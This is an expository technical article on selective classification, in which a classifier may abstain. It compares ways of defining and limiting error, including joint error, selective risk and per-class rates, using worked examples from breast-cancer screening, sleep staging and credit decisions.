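# Measuring and Limiting Error in Selective Prediction: Error Among Accepted Inputs and Error Within Each Class

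## Background: classifiers that may decline to answer

A classifier takes an input, such as an X-ray image, and returns one label from a fixed list. In selective classification, called classification with a reject option in older work, it may instead return no label and leave the input to a human expert or a further test. The system then answers fewer inputs, but makes fewer mistakes if it abstains on those it would have mislabeled. The idea dates from the 1950s, when engineers were building machines to read the characters printed on bank cheques. Medical imaging is now a common use, and *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies the same framework to the reasoning of language models.

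In the Dutch breast-cancer screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), describes a study of an alternative in which an AI model decides alone when its uncertainty is low and two radiologists read the remaining exams. For each exam, the model outputs a probability of malignancy and an estimate of how uncertain that probability is. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center applied this scheme to 41,469 past exams. The model decided 38% of them alone, and the cancer detection rate was nearly unchanged, at 6.6 per 1,000 exams compared with 6.7 under double reading.

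### The parts of a selective classifier

The term "selective classification" comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, and so does the usual notation. A selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$. The predictor $f$ assigns a label to every input. The acceptance rule $g$ decides whether anyone gets to see that label: if $g(x) = 1$ the system accepts $x$ and answers $f(x)$, and if $g(x) = 0$ it abstains. So $f$ computes a label even for the mammograms that go to the radiologists, but the label has no effect. (El-Yaniv and Wiener also let $g(x)$ lie between 0 and 1, in which case the system accepts $x$ with that probability. This matters mainly for inputs exactly on a boundary.)

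Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system accepts, or $P(g(X) = 1)$. It was 0.38 in the Dutch study.

In most systems $g$ has two ingredients, a confidence score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$:

$$g(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } s(x) \ge \tau, \qquad g(x) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Raising $\tau$ lowers coverage. A single trained model and score therefore give a family of selective classifiers, one for each threshold, and someone has to choose among them.

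Two exams from the study show the effect of that choice. The model gave a 67-year-old woman with an invasive cancer a malignancy score of 40, too low for recall. But its uncertainty was 0.86, so the hybrid scheme would have sent her exam to the radiologists, who had recalled her in the actual screening round. A 52-year-old woman with an early-stage cancer got a score of 30 with an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain, so the scheme would not have recalled her. Hers is the only screen-detected cancer that RSNA lists as missed in this way. A stricter threshold would have sent her exam to the radiologists too, along with more exams of healthy women.

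What the score ought to track is the pointwise error,

$$r(x) = P(Y \ne f(x) \mid X = x),$$

the probability that the prediction at input $x$ is wrong. One can picture it as the share of wrong labels among all exams that look exactly like $x$. If one in ten such exams turns out to be cancer and $f$ answers "healthy", then $r(x) = 0.1$, and no cleverer predictor working from the same image can get below that. The pointwise error is a fact about the predictor and the population, whatever number the model itself puts out. Nobody observes it directly, because each exam comes once, with one outcome.

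An ideal score would rank inputs by $r(x)$, so that the system accepts the safest inputs first as the threshold falls. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a score falls short of this ideal. At a given coverage, they take the average of $1 - r(x)$ over the inputs that a perfect ranking would accept and subtract the average over the inputs that the actual score accepts. The difference is the accuracy lost purely because the score ranks inputs imperfectly.

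### Thresholding the softmax

A neural network classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest $p_k(x)$. The simplest way to build a selective classifier is to train such a network in the ordinary way, use the largest $p_k(x)$ as the confidence score, and abstain when that score falls below $\tau$.

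Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call this score the softmax response. They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which needs more computation because it runs the network many times with random units switched off and treats the spread of the answers as uncertainty. The two methods did about equally well on two small image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, when each method answered 60% of the images, softmax response got about 10% of its answers wrong and dropout more than 20%. Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020), in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, judged that losses and architectures designed for selective classification had beaten softmax response only marginally, and proposed a method that did better at low error levels. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still treats softmax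 response as the canonical baseline.

Softmax outputs are often poor probabilities. Verboom notes that deep networks reading mammograms tend to be overconfident, so the probability of malignancy alone is not always a good guide to certainty. Thresholding can still work because it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time when its top output is 0.99 and 70% of the time when it is 0.90. It is badly overconfident, but it still ranks the safer inputs above the riskier ones, so a higher threshold can compensate. Overconfidence does harm when it is uneven, so that some wrong answers score above right ones. Fixing this requires a score that ranks the inputs differently. Rescaling that preserves the order cannot do so, which is why Rabanser and Papernot find that the usual after-the-fact corrections of a network's probabilities do little for selective performance.

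A system can also decide which inputs to accept without thresholding a score. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the case in which some predictor in a known family is always right. In that case, the system can keep every predictor that fits the training data and abstain whenever any two of them disagree. It then never errs on an input it accepts, and they prove that no other rule with that property has higher coverage. Thresholding a soft score does not in general reproduce this rule. The result requires noise-free labels, though, and in most real data even the best predictor is sometimes wrong.

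### Chow's rule

The oldest answer to the question of where to put the threshold comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition at the Burroughs Corporation and later at IBM. His papers of 1957 and 1970 both appear in Agrawala's reprint volume *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow put a price on each outcome. Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost $c$. At input $x$, answering costs $r(x)$ on average and abstaining costs $c$. The cheaper choice is therefore:

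$$\text{abstain when } r(x) > c, \ \text{ answer when } r(x) < c,$$

and at equality either will do. The total cost is just the average of these costs over all inputs, so a system that takes the cheaper option at every single input also has the lowest total.

Chow stated the rule for a predictor that always picks the most probable class. For that predictor, $r(x)$ equals one minus the largest class probability, so the system abstains when the largest probability is below $1 - c$. If the losses are given on another scale, with $W_c$ for a correct answer, $W_r$ for a rejection and $W_e$ for an error, then $c = (W_r - W_c)/(W_e - W_c)$. For example, if a clinic sends rejected cases for a double reading, and assigns zero loss to a correct answer and fifty times as much loss to an error as to a double reading, then $c = 0.02$. With two classes, the most probable class has probability at least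 one half, so the system never abstains when $c$ is one half or more.

An example in the 1970 paper shows the size of the effect. Two classes are equally common, and the system sees a single measurement that follows a bell curve in each class, with the same spread. The best rule is to abstain in a band around the midpoint between the two averages. If the averages are two standard deviations apart and $c = 0.1$, the band extends about 1.1 standard deviations to either side of the midpoint. Of 1,000 inputs, the system abstains on about 521, answers 479 and gets 18 wrong. If it had to answer every input, it would get 159 wrong. Counting each error as 1 and each abstention as 0.1, the total loss drops from 159 to about 70, of which 52 comes from abstentions. The system would have labeled most of those 521 inputs correctly, which is typical, since avoiding one error usually takes more than one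 abstention.

Chow assumed that the designer knows the class probabilities. In practice, people substitute the softmax output. Overconfidence then matters again, this time even if the ranking is perfect, because the rule compares the value of $r(x)$ with a fixed threshold. A network that outputs 0.99 where it should output 0.90 will answer inputs that the clinic with $c = 0.02$ should send to its doctors.

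### From a price to a limit

It is hard to set the penalties for declining to answer and for answering wrongly. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of weighing the disengagement of an autopilot against a mistake by it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, point out that the two penalties may not even share a unit. In screening, declining to answer takes up radiologists' hours, while errors are missed cancers and needless recalls.

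People who cannot say how much worse an error is than a declined answer can often say how much error they will tolerate. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe an ideal system in which the user enters a tolerable error, say 2%, and gets back a classifier that stays within it while answering as many inputs as possible. The user also learns if the limit cannot be met at any useful coverage. Let $\text{err}(f,g)$ be the error of the system, under whichever definition of error is chosen. The requirement then takes one of two forms.

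$$\text{Most coverage under an error limit:} \quad \max_{f,g}\ P(g(X)=1) \ \text{ subject to } \ \text{err}(f,g) \le \varepsilon$$

$$\text{Least error at a required coverage:} \quad \min_{f,g}\ \text{err}(f,g) \ \text{ subject to } \ P(g(X)=1) \ge \kappa$$

Franc and colleagues call these the bounded-improvement and bounded-abstention models and credit both to a 2005 paper by Tadeusz Pietraszek. The second is older, at least in substance, because in 1957 Chow derived the rule with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. He offered it as an alternative for designers who did not want to weigh one kind of mistake against another. With a suitable way of counting error, both models have threshold solutions that accept the inputs with the lowest $r(x)$, as Chow's rule does.

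Each form needs both its constraint and its objective. A system that abstains on everything makes no errors, so an error limit is of little use unless the system also tries to maximize coverage. Requiring 100% coverage gives an ordinary classifier. Which form fits depends on whether the application limits coverage or error. A screening service with a fixed number of radiologists knows how many exams they can read, and so how many the model must take. A regulator is more likely to start from the error. Gangrade and colleagues prefer the error limit because they see very low error as the reason to allow abstention, but they leave the choice to the application.

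The limits also require less of the confidence score than a penalty for declining to answer does. With labelled examples, one can lower the threshold step by step and measure the error as it rises towards $\varepsilon$, so the score has to rank the inputs well but need not be a true probability.

### Three sets of data and one assumption

Those labelled examples should not be the ones that trained the network. A network fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so its errors on them are too few and its scores too high. Designers therefore usually split the labelled data into separate sets for fitting the predictor $f$ (training), setting the threshold (calibration), and evaluating the finished system (test). The test set must be separate from the calibration set because the designer chose the threshold for its performance on the calibration data, and some of that performance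 may be luck.

The Dutch researchers split their exams by patient into two equal groups, one to set the thresholds and one to evaluate the result. The 41,469 exams came from 15,522 women, between two and three each on average, so splitting by exam would have put some women's exams in both groups.

Geifman and El-Yaniv did much the same with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using half for calibration (which they call a training set) and half for testing. With a target of at most 1% error among the images answered, the error was 0.79% on the calibration half and 0.92% on the test half, or about 31 and 36 wrong answers at that coverage. With a 2% target, the error was 1.60% on the calibration half and 1.49% on the test half. Differences of this size, in either direction, are ordinary sampling noise. According to Rabanser and Papernot, the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples,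 so halving it takes four times as many examples.

The theory assumes that the training, calibration and test examples, and the inputs the system meets in use, are all drawn independently from one distribution. A new scanner or a younger population breaks this assumption, so a threshold that kept the error under its limit in one hospital may fail to do so in the next. More data from the original distribution cannot fix this. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports an example with gastrointestinal images. When the researchers split the images at random, their model had 100% accuracy on the most confident quarter of the test images. Under a shift in image resolution, accuracy on the most confident quarter was 85.2%. Abstaining still helped, since accuracy over all the images was 68.3%, but the random split had overestimated accuracy on the most confident images.

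The two constrained forms above leave $\text{err}(f,g)$ undefined, so anyone who sets a limit on error must first specify what the error is a fraction of. In the example with $c = 0.1$, the system got 18 inputs wrong. Whether that meets a 2% limit depends on whether we divide by all 1,000 inputs, divide by the 479 it answered, or compute the error within each class separately.

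## Choosing which error rate to limit

Suppose a screening system processes 1,000 inputs, of which 900 are truly negative and 100 positive. It answers 850 and abstains on the rest.

| | Answered "negative" | Answered "positive" | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 792 | 8 | 100 | 900 |
| Truly positive | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 802 | 48 | 150 | 1,000 |

The system gave 18 wrong answers: 8 false alarms and 10 missed positives. There are five common ways to turn these errors into a rate, which differ mainly in the denominator.

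Joint error is the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and answers wrongly, here 18 out of 1,000. Selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that it answers wrongly, here 18 out of 850.

One can also compute an error rate for each class. Class error is the share of all inputs truly of class $k$ that the system accepts and answers wrongly. The system answered 50 of the 100 positives and got 10 wrong, so their class error is 10 out of 100, with abstentions included in the denominator. Accepted class error excludes abstentions, so it is 10 out of 50. Error per predicted class is the share of wrong answers among all answers naming a given class, which is 10 out of 802 for "negative" and 8 out of 48 for "positive".

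| Rate | In symbols | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error $J$ | $P(f(X)\ne Y,\ g(X)=1)$ | 18/1,000 = 1.8% |
| Selective risk $S$ | $P(f(X)\ne Y \mid g(X)=1)$ | 18/850 = 2.1% |
| Class error $E_k$ | $P(f(X)\ne Y,\ g(X)=1 \mid Y=k)$ | negatives 8/900 = 0.9%, positives 10/100 = 10% |
| Accepted class error $A_k$ | $P(f(X)\ne Y \mid Y=k,\ g(X)=1)$ | negatives 8/800 = 1%, positives 10/50 = 20% |
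| Error per predicted class $D_k$ | $P(Y\ne k \mid f(X)=k,\ g(X)=1)$ | "negative" 10/802 = 1.2%, "positive" 8/48 = 16.7% |

If a regulator required "at most 2% error", this system would pass on joint error and narrowly fail on selective risk. Its accepted class error for positives would be ten times the limit.

### How the rates are related

Write $\phi = P(g(X)=1)$ for coverage. By the definition of conditional probability,

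$$S = \frac{J}{\phi},$$

which in the example is 1.8% divided by 0.85. The two rates nearly agree when the system answers almost everything and drift apart as it answers less. Since $\phi$ is at most one, a limit on selective risk is at least as strict as the same limit on joint error.

An example from Gangrade and colleagues shows how much joint error and selective risk can differ. Each input is a number $x$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and $x$ is the probability that the input belongs to the first of two classes. Predictions are most reliable near 0 and 1, so the best system accepts every input within some distance $t$ of either end. Its coverage is $2t$, its joint error is $t^2$, and its selective risk is $t/2$. If joint error is limited to 1%, $t$ can be 0.1, so the system answers 20% of inputs, and 5% of those answers are wrong. If selective risk is limited to 1% instead, $t$ can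 be only 0.02 and coverage drops to 4%.

Next, let $\pi_k = P(Y=k)$ be the frequency of class $k$. Every wrong answer belongs to exactly one true class, so the joint error is the average of the class errors, weighted by how common the classes are:

$$J = \sum_k \pi_k E_k.$$

In the example, $0.9 \times 0.89\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1.8\%$. No term in the sum is negative, so if $J \le \varepsilon$ then each $\pi_k E_k \le \varepsilon$ as well, and

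$$E_k \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\pi_k}.$$

A joint limit can give a rare class little protection. With $\varepsilon = 2\%$ and positives making up a tenth of inputs, all 20 permitted errors per 1,000 inputs could fall on the 100 positives, for a class error of 20%. If the class is rarer than $\varepsilon$, the system can get every member of it wrong and still meet the limit. In the Dutch screening study, double reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 exams. A system that always answered "healthy" would miss all of them, yet its joint error would be only about 0.7%, as would its selective risk, because it never abstains.

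Class error and accepted class error differ by the share of the class that the system accepts, $\phi_k = P(g(X)=1 \mid Y=k)$:

$$E_k = \phi_k A_k.$$

The system accepts half of the positives, so their class error is half their accepted class error. Selective risk is the average of the accepted class errors, weighted by each class's share of the accepted inputs. Positives are 10% of all inputs but only 5.9% of the accepted ones, because the system abstains on them more often. Their 20% accepted class error therefore gets little weight in the selective risk of 2.1%.

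The identities also show which rates a system can improve without classifying any better. Suppose it withholds its answers for a random half of the 850 accepted inputs. On average, joint error falls to 0.9% and the class error for positives falls to 5%, while selective risk, accepted class error and error per predicted class do not change. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) object to limits that keep abstentions in the denominator on the grounds that a rule may make few errors only because it seldom makes a decision.

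Dividing by accepted inputs removes that loophole, but a system can still lower its selective risk by abstaining on a whole class. Suppose the system abstained on all 100 positives and treated the negatives as before. Selective risk would fall from 2.1% to 1%, and joint error from 1.8% to 0.8%. The class error for positives would be zero. Their accepted class error would be 0/0, which Rava and Gang count as zero by convention. Only the error rate among "positive" answers would get worse, since all eight remaining ones would be false alarms. No real system has access to the true class, but a threshold can have nearly the same effect when one class is much harder to recognize than the others.

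### Pooled rates

Joint error and selective risk both count all mistakes together, regardless of class. Gangrade and colleagues limit joint error because it is simple and directly controls a classifier's ordinary error rate. They say that most of their method would carry over to two alternatives, selective risk and class error, with minimal changes. Joint error is simple partly because it is a sum, with one term for wrong answers of "1", one for wrong answers of "2", and so on. Selective risk divides this sum by coverage, so changing the region where the system answers "1" alters the weight of every other answer.

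Joint error is also the rate to use when abstaining has a known penalty $c$. Chow's rule minimizes the joint error plus $c$ times the share of inputs rejected, as *Near-optimal Individualized Treatment Recommendations* sets out. A clinic that pays for each error and each second reading can add up its bill this way, but it can't work out the bill from a selective risk of 2% without also knowing the coverage.

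*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls the same quantity the generalized risk and recommends it for comparing systems across many thresholds. It describes the rate as the risk of a silent failure, assessed over all predictions before the system decides which to reject. A silent failure is a wrong prediction that the system does not flag for anyone to check. Someone responsible for the whole stream of inputs cares about the number of silent failures per 1,000 inputs.

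A doctor who reads only the accepted answers, however, does not benefit from the 150 inputs that the system did not answer, and 2.1% of the answers she reads are wrong. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) measures this kind of performance by selective risk, the average loss over accepted inputs, and always reports it together with coverage. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) also starts from selective risk. Its illustration sets a target of 1% error among automated decisions, on a problem where the two classes overlap so much that no classifier could reach that target while answering every input.

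They combine the target with the goal of leaving as few cases undecided as possible, so that human experts do not get more work than necessary. Selective risk does not determine the total number of errors. At 2%, a system that answers 100 inputs gives 2 wrong answers, and one that answers 900 gives 18. A hospital that raises coverage while holding selective risk fixed will therefore see more mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the humans would have been wrong on the same cases, which none of the five rates measures.

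### Rates for each true class

A separate error limit for each class is useful when mistakes have different consequences. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, note that a high-risk patient who is missed may suffer severe harm to their health, while a healthy patient flagged by mistake may undergo needless tests. They also point to imbalanced classes, where the overall error can be small even if the rarer class has a high error rate. If every input must get an answer, lowering one class's error usually raises the other's, so it may be impossible to meet both limits. Abstaining on some inputs makes it possible to meet both.

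Lei (2014), in *Classification with confidence*, gives each of two classes a region of the input space that must contain a specified share of that class, say 90% of the positives. Wang and Qiao (2018), in *Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines*, describe a classifier that gives an input in only one region that region's label and abstains where the regions overlap, because inputs there are ambiguous. A positive in the overlap still counts toward the 90%, since it is inside the region for positives. If the two regions together cover the whole input space, any positive outside the region for positives lies only in the region for negatives, so the classifier labels it negative. Lei's requirement therefore limits the class error for positives to 10%.

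Keeping abstentions in the denominator makes sense when someone competent reviews those cases. In the example, the machine gave a false all-clear to 10 of the 100 positives and abstained on 50, which will get the usual expert reading. For a health service that wants to know what share of positive patients automation has harmed, 10% is the relevant figure. But it understates how often the machine is wrong when it decides on a positive case, because the machine answered only 50 positives and got 10 of them, or 20%, wrong.

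Accepted class error gives that second figure. Lin, Glass and colleagues (2022), in *SCRIB*, limit it for any number of classes, with a separate target for each, on medical tasks such as sorting brain recordings into stages of sleep. Rava and Gang limit it for two classes, calling the two rates selective type I and type II errors. They object to selective risk because it can stay small while the error is large for a class that contributes few decisions, such as the positives in the example. Ndaoud and colleagues study the same two error rates as well as selective risk.

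The drawback of limiting the error within each class is that the system may leave many inputs undecided. Rava and Gang tested their method on data about 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, predicting who would have a recorded reoffence within two years. The classes were similar in size (3,363 without a recorded reoffence and 2,809 with one) but overlapped heavily. When both accepted class errors had to stay below 30%, the method left 35.5% of people undecided on average. This rose to 64.0% with a limit of 25%, and to 95.8% with a limit of 20%. Some of this is a safety margin, needed to show from a limited sample that the limits are met. Still, a designer who sets both limits at 20% on similar data will get a system that leaves almost everyone undecided.

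Accepted class error is also harder to measure for a rare class. In the example, it is computed from 50 accepted positives, so one more miss would raise it by two percentage points but would raise selective risk by only about a tenth of a point.

### Error per predicted class

Often the person who has to act knows the classifier's answer but not the true class. A bank that has classified an applicant as a likely defaulter wants to know how often that verdict is wrong. Rava, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved*, limit this rate, which they call the false selection rate. Strictly, theirs is the expected fraction of wrong answers in a finite batch, while $D_k$ is the corresponding probability for the whole population. In their mortgage example, the lender suffers a default if it wrongly approves an applicant and loses a profit if it wrongly rejects one. The lender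 asks applicants it neither approves nor rejects for more information, and they may resubmit. The researchers treat such an indecision as a wasted opportunity, not an error, and minimize the number of indecisions while keeping within the error limits.

Following up alarms takes time and money, which is another reason to use this rate. *The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition* (2009) considers a detector that wrongly flags 5% of the inputs with no target. Given 1,000 such inputs, it will raise about 50 false alarms that someone has to follow up. If the batch also contained ten real targets and the detector found them all, five out of six alarms would still be false. This detector would meet a 5% limit on the class error for inputs without a target, but not the same limit on the error of the answer "target".

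Even when each answer is usually right, the system can still misclassify many members of one class. In the example, the answer "negative" is wrong only 1.2% of the time, yet 20% of accepted positives receive it. Removing all eight false alarms would make every "positive" answer right, but it would leave both of these rates essentially unchanged. The missed positives are too few to make much difference among about 800 correct negatives. Rava and Gang give this as their reason for moving from error per predicted class, which Rava had used earlier, to accepted class error.

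A designer should not set a separate limit for each answer when only the pooled rate matters. *Controlling FSR in Selective Classification* (2023) argues that controlling the rate separately for each predicted class is not optimal for controlling it overall. Separate limits prevent the system from offsetting somewhat riskier "positive" answers with very safe "negative" ones. This reduces coverage without any benefit if a wrong "positive" is no worse than a wrong "negative", but the designer should prevent such offsetting if a wrong "positive" is much worse.

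### Names that do not settle the question

The literature has no agreed vocabulary, and "class-conditional error" is especially easy to misread. Kalan and colleagues use it for class error, which includes abstentions in the denominator. Rava and Gang use "class-conditional error control" to mean limiting errors among only those inputs of a class that received a definite answer. If a contract limited the class-conditional error for positives to 10%, the example system would therefore meet the limit under the first definition but not under the second, which gives an error of 20%.

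Hanczar and Dougherty (2008), in *Classification with reject option in gene expression data*, add a further quantity with a similar name. They wanted to predict tumour types from gene activity, and argued that a classifier wrong for 20% of patients may be useless, while one that handles only some patients, very accurately, can be worth having. They call joint error the "error" and selective risk the "conditional error". Their "conditional error of class $C_2$" is

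$$P(f(X)=C_1,\ Y=C_2 \mid g(X)=1),$$

the share of all accepted inputs that are of class $C_2$ and answered wrongly. In the example this gives 8/850 = 0.9% for negatives and 10/850 = 1.2% for positives, which add up to the selective risk. As a limit it protects a rare class poorly. Positives are 5.9% of the accepted inputs, so with a 6% limit the system could get all of them wrong.

Their results do not fit this formula well. In one experiment with equally common classes, answering every input gave about 15% error, which could be split into two shares of 7.5%. Limiting each share to 10% should have required few abstentions, but their classifier rejected about 60% of the inputs and had a selective risk of about 10%. They seem to have limited something closer to accepted class error or error per predicted class. Kalan and colleagues describe their constraints only as class-specific and conditional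 on non-rejection, which would fit any of these readings.

| Rate | Other names in use |
|---|---|
| Joint error | raw error (Gangrade and colleagues), error (Hanczar and Dougherty), generalized risk (*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*) |
| Selective risk | conditional error (Hanczar and Dougherty), overall risk (Lin and colleagues) |
| Class error | class-conditional error (Kalan and colleagues), non-coverage rate (Wang and Qiao) |
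| Accepted class error | selective type I and type II error (Rava and Gang), class-specific risk (Lin and colleagues) |
| Error per predicted class | false selection rate for a class (Rava and colleagues) |

### Making the choice

A designer can get from the application to a rate by answering four questions in order.

1. Who is harmed by a wrong answer? List the possible mistakes and who pays for each. If all mistakes cost about the same and fall on the same party, a pooled rate is enough and leaves the system the most freedom. If a missed positive harms a patient and a false alarm mostly costs the clinic time, set a limit for each class. The limits need not be equal.

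2. Who sees only the accepted answers? Someone who relies on those answers needs a rate with accepted inputs in the denominator. If that person must act on the answer without learning the true class, as the bank must, use error per predicted class. To check that the machine's decisions treat the members of each class well, use accepted class error. Someone who answers for the whole stream, including the cases that go to humans, can use joint error or class error.

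3. Is abstaining on a rare class itself a harm? Lin and colleagues note that the sleep stage called N1 is hard to recognize and of great clinical interest, and that a system with only an overall limit rejects it disproportionately. None of the five rates prevents this, because none counts an abstention as an error. The remedy is a further requirement on $\phi_k$, for example that the system accept at least 60% of N1 recordings.

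4. Will the class frequencies change? Class error and accepted class error depend only on what the inputs look like within each class, so they stay the same if positives merely become more common. The other three rates can move even though nothing about the classifier has changed.

An application can need limits on more than one error rate. In a breast-screening programme that works like the Dutch scheme, a missed cancer harms the patient far more than a false alarm does, so cancers need their own limit. When the model abstains, the woman gets the reading she would have had anyway, so the abstention does her no harm, and class error is a reasonable measure of the cancers missed because of automation. Class error can also be compared between a programme for women in their fifties and one for older women, provided that cancers look alike in both. But if the programme also sends women a letter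 saying that the model found nothing, it should limit the error rate among "negative" answers too, because that is the chance that the letter is wrong.

The choice is different for sleep staging, where an abstention leaves a gap in the record until a technician fills it. The gaps would be concentrated in N1, the stage the clinician most wants to see. A limit on class error would encourage abstention on N1, because each abstention counts as an input the system did not get wrong. It is safer to limit accepted class error and set a minimum acceptance rate for N1.

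Whichever error rate is limited, the specification should define its numerator and denominator and how to handle a denominator of zero. If the system accepts no positives in a test, the accepted class error for positives is undefined. Software that reports it as 0% will make the system look perfect on positives even though it accepted none.

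## What a limit on error among accepted inputs permits

The screening system in the example met a 2% limit on joint error and narrowly failed the same limit on selective risk. For a given level $\varepsilon$, the feasible set of each limit contains all the selective classifiers that satisfy it:

$$\mathcal{F}_J(\varepsilon)=\{(f,g):\ J\le\varepsilon\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_S(\varepsilon)=\{(f,g):\ \phi>0,\ S\le\varepsilon\}.$$

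The condition $\phi>0$ is there because selective risk has no value when the system accepts nothing.

### The selective limit is stricter

Since $J=\phi S$ and coverage is at most one, every rule in $\mathcal{F}_S(\varepsilon)$ is also in $\mathcal{F}_J(\varepsilon)$. The converse is false. For example, a system that answers 100 of 1,000 inputs and gets 10 of them wrong has a joint error of 1% but a selective risk of 10%.

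Dividing the joint limit $J\le\varepsilon$ by coverage $\phi$ gives $S\le\varepsilon/\phi$, a limit on selective risk that loosens as the system answers fewer inputs. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, a system that answers half of its inputs may get 2% of its answers wrong, one that answers a tenth may get 10% wrong, and one that answers 1% may get them all wrong.

Both limits can also be written in terms of the pointwise error. Since $J=E[g(X)\,r(X)]$ and $\phi=E[g(X)]$, they become

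$$\text{joint:}\quad E[g(X)\,r(X)]\le\varepsilon, \qquad\qquad \text{selective:}\quad E[g(X)\,(r(X)-\varepsilon)]\le 0.$$

*On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa, 2019) uses the second form, which avoids dividing by coverage. *LEC* (2025) also controls the risk among accepted answers through a linear constraint on indicators of acceptance and error.

The joint limit requires the sum of $r(x)$ over accepted inputs, weighted by their probability, to be at most $\varepsilon$, so each accepted input uses up part of a fixed allowance. The selective limit requires the same weighted sum of $r(x) - \varepsilon$ to be at most zero. Accepting inputs with $r(x)$ below $\varepsilon$ therefore makes room for others with $r(x)$ above $\varepsilon$.

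### Abstaining on everything

A system that never answers meets every joint limit. Franc and colleagues exclude such a system under a selective limit by defining selective risk only when coverage is above zero.

Other researchers assign an error value to the case where the system accepts nothing. For each batch of test inputs, Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, divide the total loss on the accepted inputs by the number accepted, or by one if there are none, and then average the result over batches. A batch with no accepted inputs therefore counts as zero error. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) uses the same convention, and its algorithm may discard a whole selection of patients when the evidence is weak. Discarding a selection can never raise the measured error, because an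 empty selection is defined to have zero error.

Counting an empty batch as zero error can hide a high error rate among accepted inputs if empty batches are common. Suppose a system accepts nothing in nine batches out of ten, and in the tenth it gets 20% of its answers wrong. The average over batches is 2%, but 20% of the answers it gives are wrong. The discrepancy disappears when nearly every batch contains some accepted inputs. Bai and Jin note that in large batches their measure comes close to ordinary selective risk.

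### Abstaining on more inputs

Suppose a system withholds some of the answers it used to give. Its joint error cannot rise, because each withheld answer removes a non-negative term from $E[g(X)\,r(X)]$. Its selective risk can rise. If the withheld answers made up a share $w$ of the old ones and had an average error of $a$, then the old selective risk was a weighted average,

$$S_{\text{old}}=w\,a+(1-w)\,S_{\text{new}},$$

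so the new one is higher whenever $a<S_{\text{old}}$. The screening system in the example gave 850 answers, of which 18 were wrong. If it withheld 200 of the correct ones, its joint error would stay at 1.8%, but its selective risk would go from 2.1% to 2.8%. This could happen if a hospital decided to have doctors read every exam from patients under 50, and those were the exams the machine found easy.

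Raising the threshold on a perfect score cannot have this effect, because it removes the inputs with the highest $r(x)$ first. Real scores sometimes rank a wrong answer near the top. Suppose the highest-scoring of 1,000 inputs gets a wrong answer and the next 99 get right ones. As the threshold falls, selective risk starts at 100%, drops to 50% after two answers and reaches 1% after a hundred, while joint error stays at 0.1%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* attributes some counterintuitive rankings of confidence scores to the excessive weight of such confident failures in selective risk. These failures also make a threshold harder to set on calibration data, since selective risk may cross its limit several times as the threshold moves.

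### When every answer is equally uncertain

Random abstention does not change selective risk, but it can bring any system within a limit on joint error. If a system's joint error $J$ exceeds the limit $\varepsilon$, keeping a random share $\varepsilon/J$ of its answers reduces joint error to $\varepsilon$.

Label noise gives the clearest case. Suppose there are two classes and the label differs from the best prediction 20% of the time at every input. Then the best predictor has $r(x)=0.2$ everywhere, and no predictor does better at any input. A system using this predictor with coverage $\phi$ has a joint error of $0.2\,\phi$, so it meets a 10% joint limit by answering half of the inputs. It could choose that half by tossing a coin, or by answering only for patients with even record numbers. Wrong answers per 1,000 inputs fall from 200 to 100, but 20% of the answers a doctor reads are still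 wrong.

No system that answers any inputs can meet a 10% selective limit here, because selective risk is an average of $r(x)$ over the accepted inputs, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. A selective limit of $\varepsilon$ can be met with non-zero coverage exactly when inputs with $r(x)\le\varepsilon$ have positive probability. A joint limit of $\varepsilon$ can always be met. If the system's error rate when it answers every input is $R$, abstaining at random is enough to meet the limit with coverage $\varepsilon/R$, or with full coverage if $R\le\varepsilon$.

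*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a lower bound on how much abstention a selective limit requires. Let $M$ be the highest risk that any input can have. The overall error $R$ is an average over accepted inputs, whose error must average at most $\varepsilon$, and rejected inputs, whose error is at most $M$. So $R\le\phi\,\varepsilon+(1-\phi)M$, and for $R>\varepsilon$ this rearranges to

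$$1-\phi\ \ge\ \frac{R-\varepsilon}{M-\varepsilon}.$$

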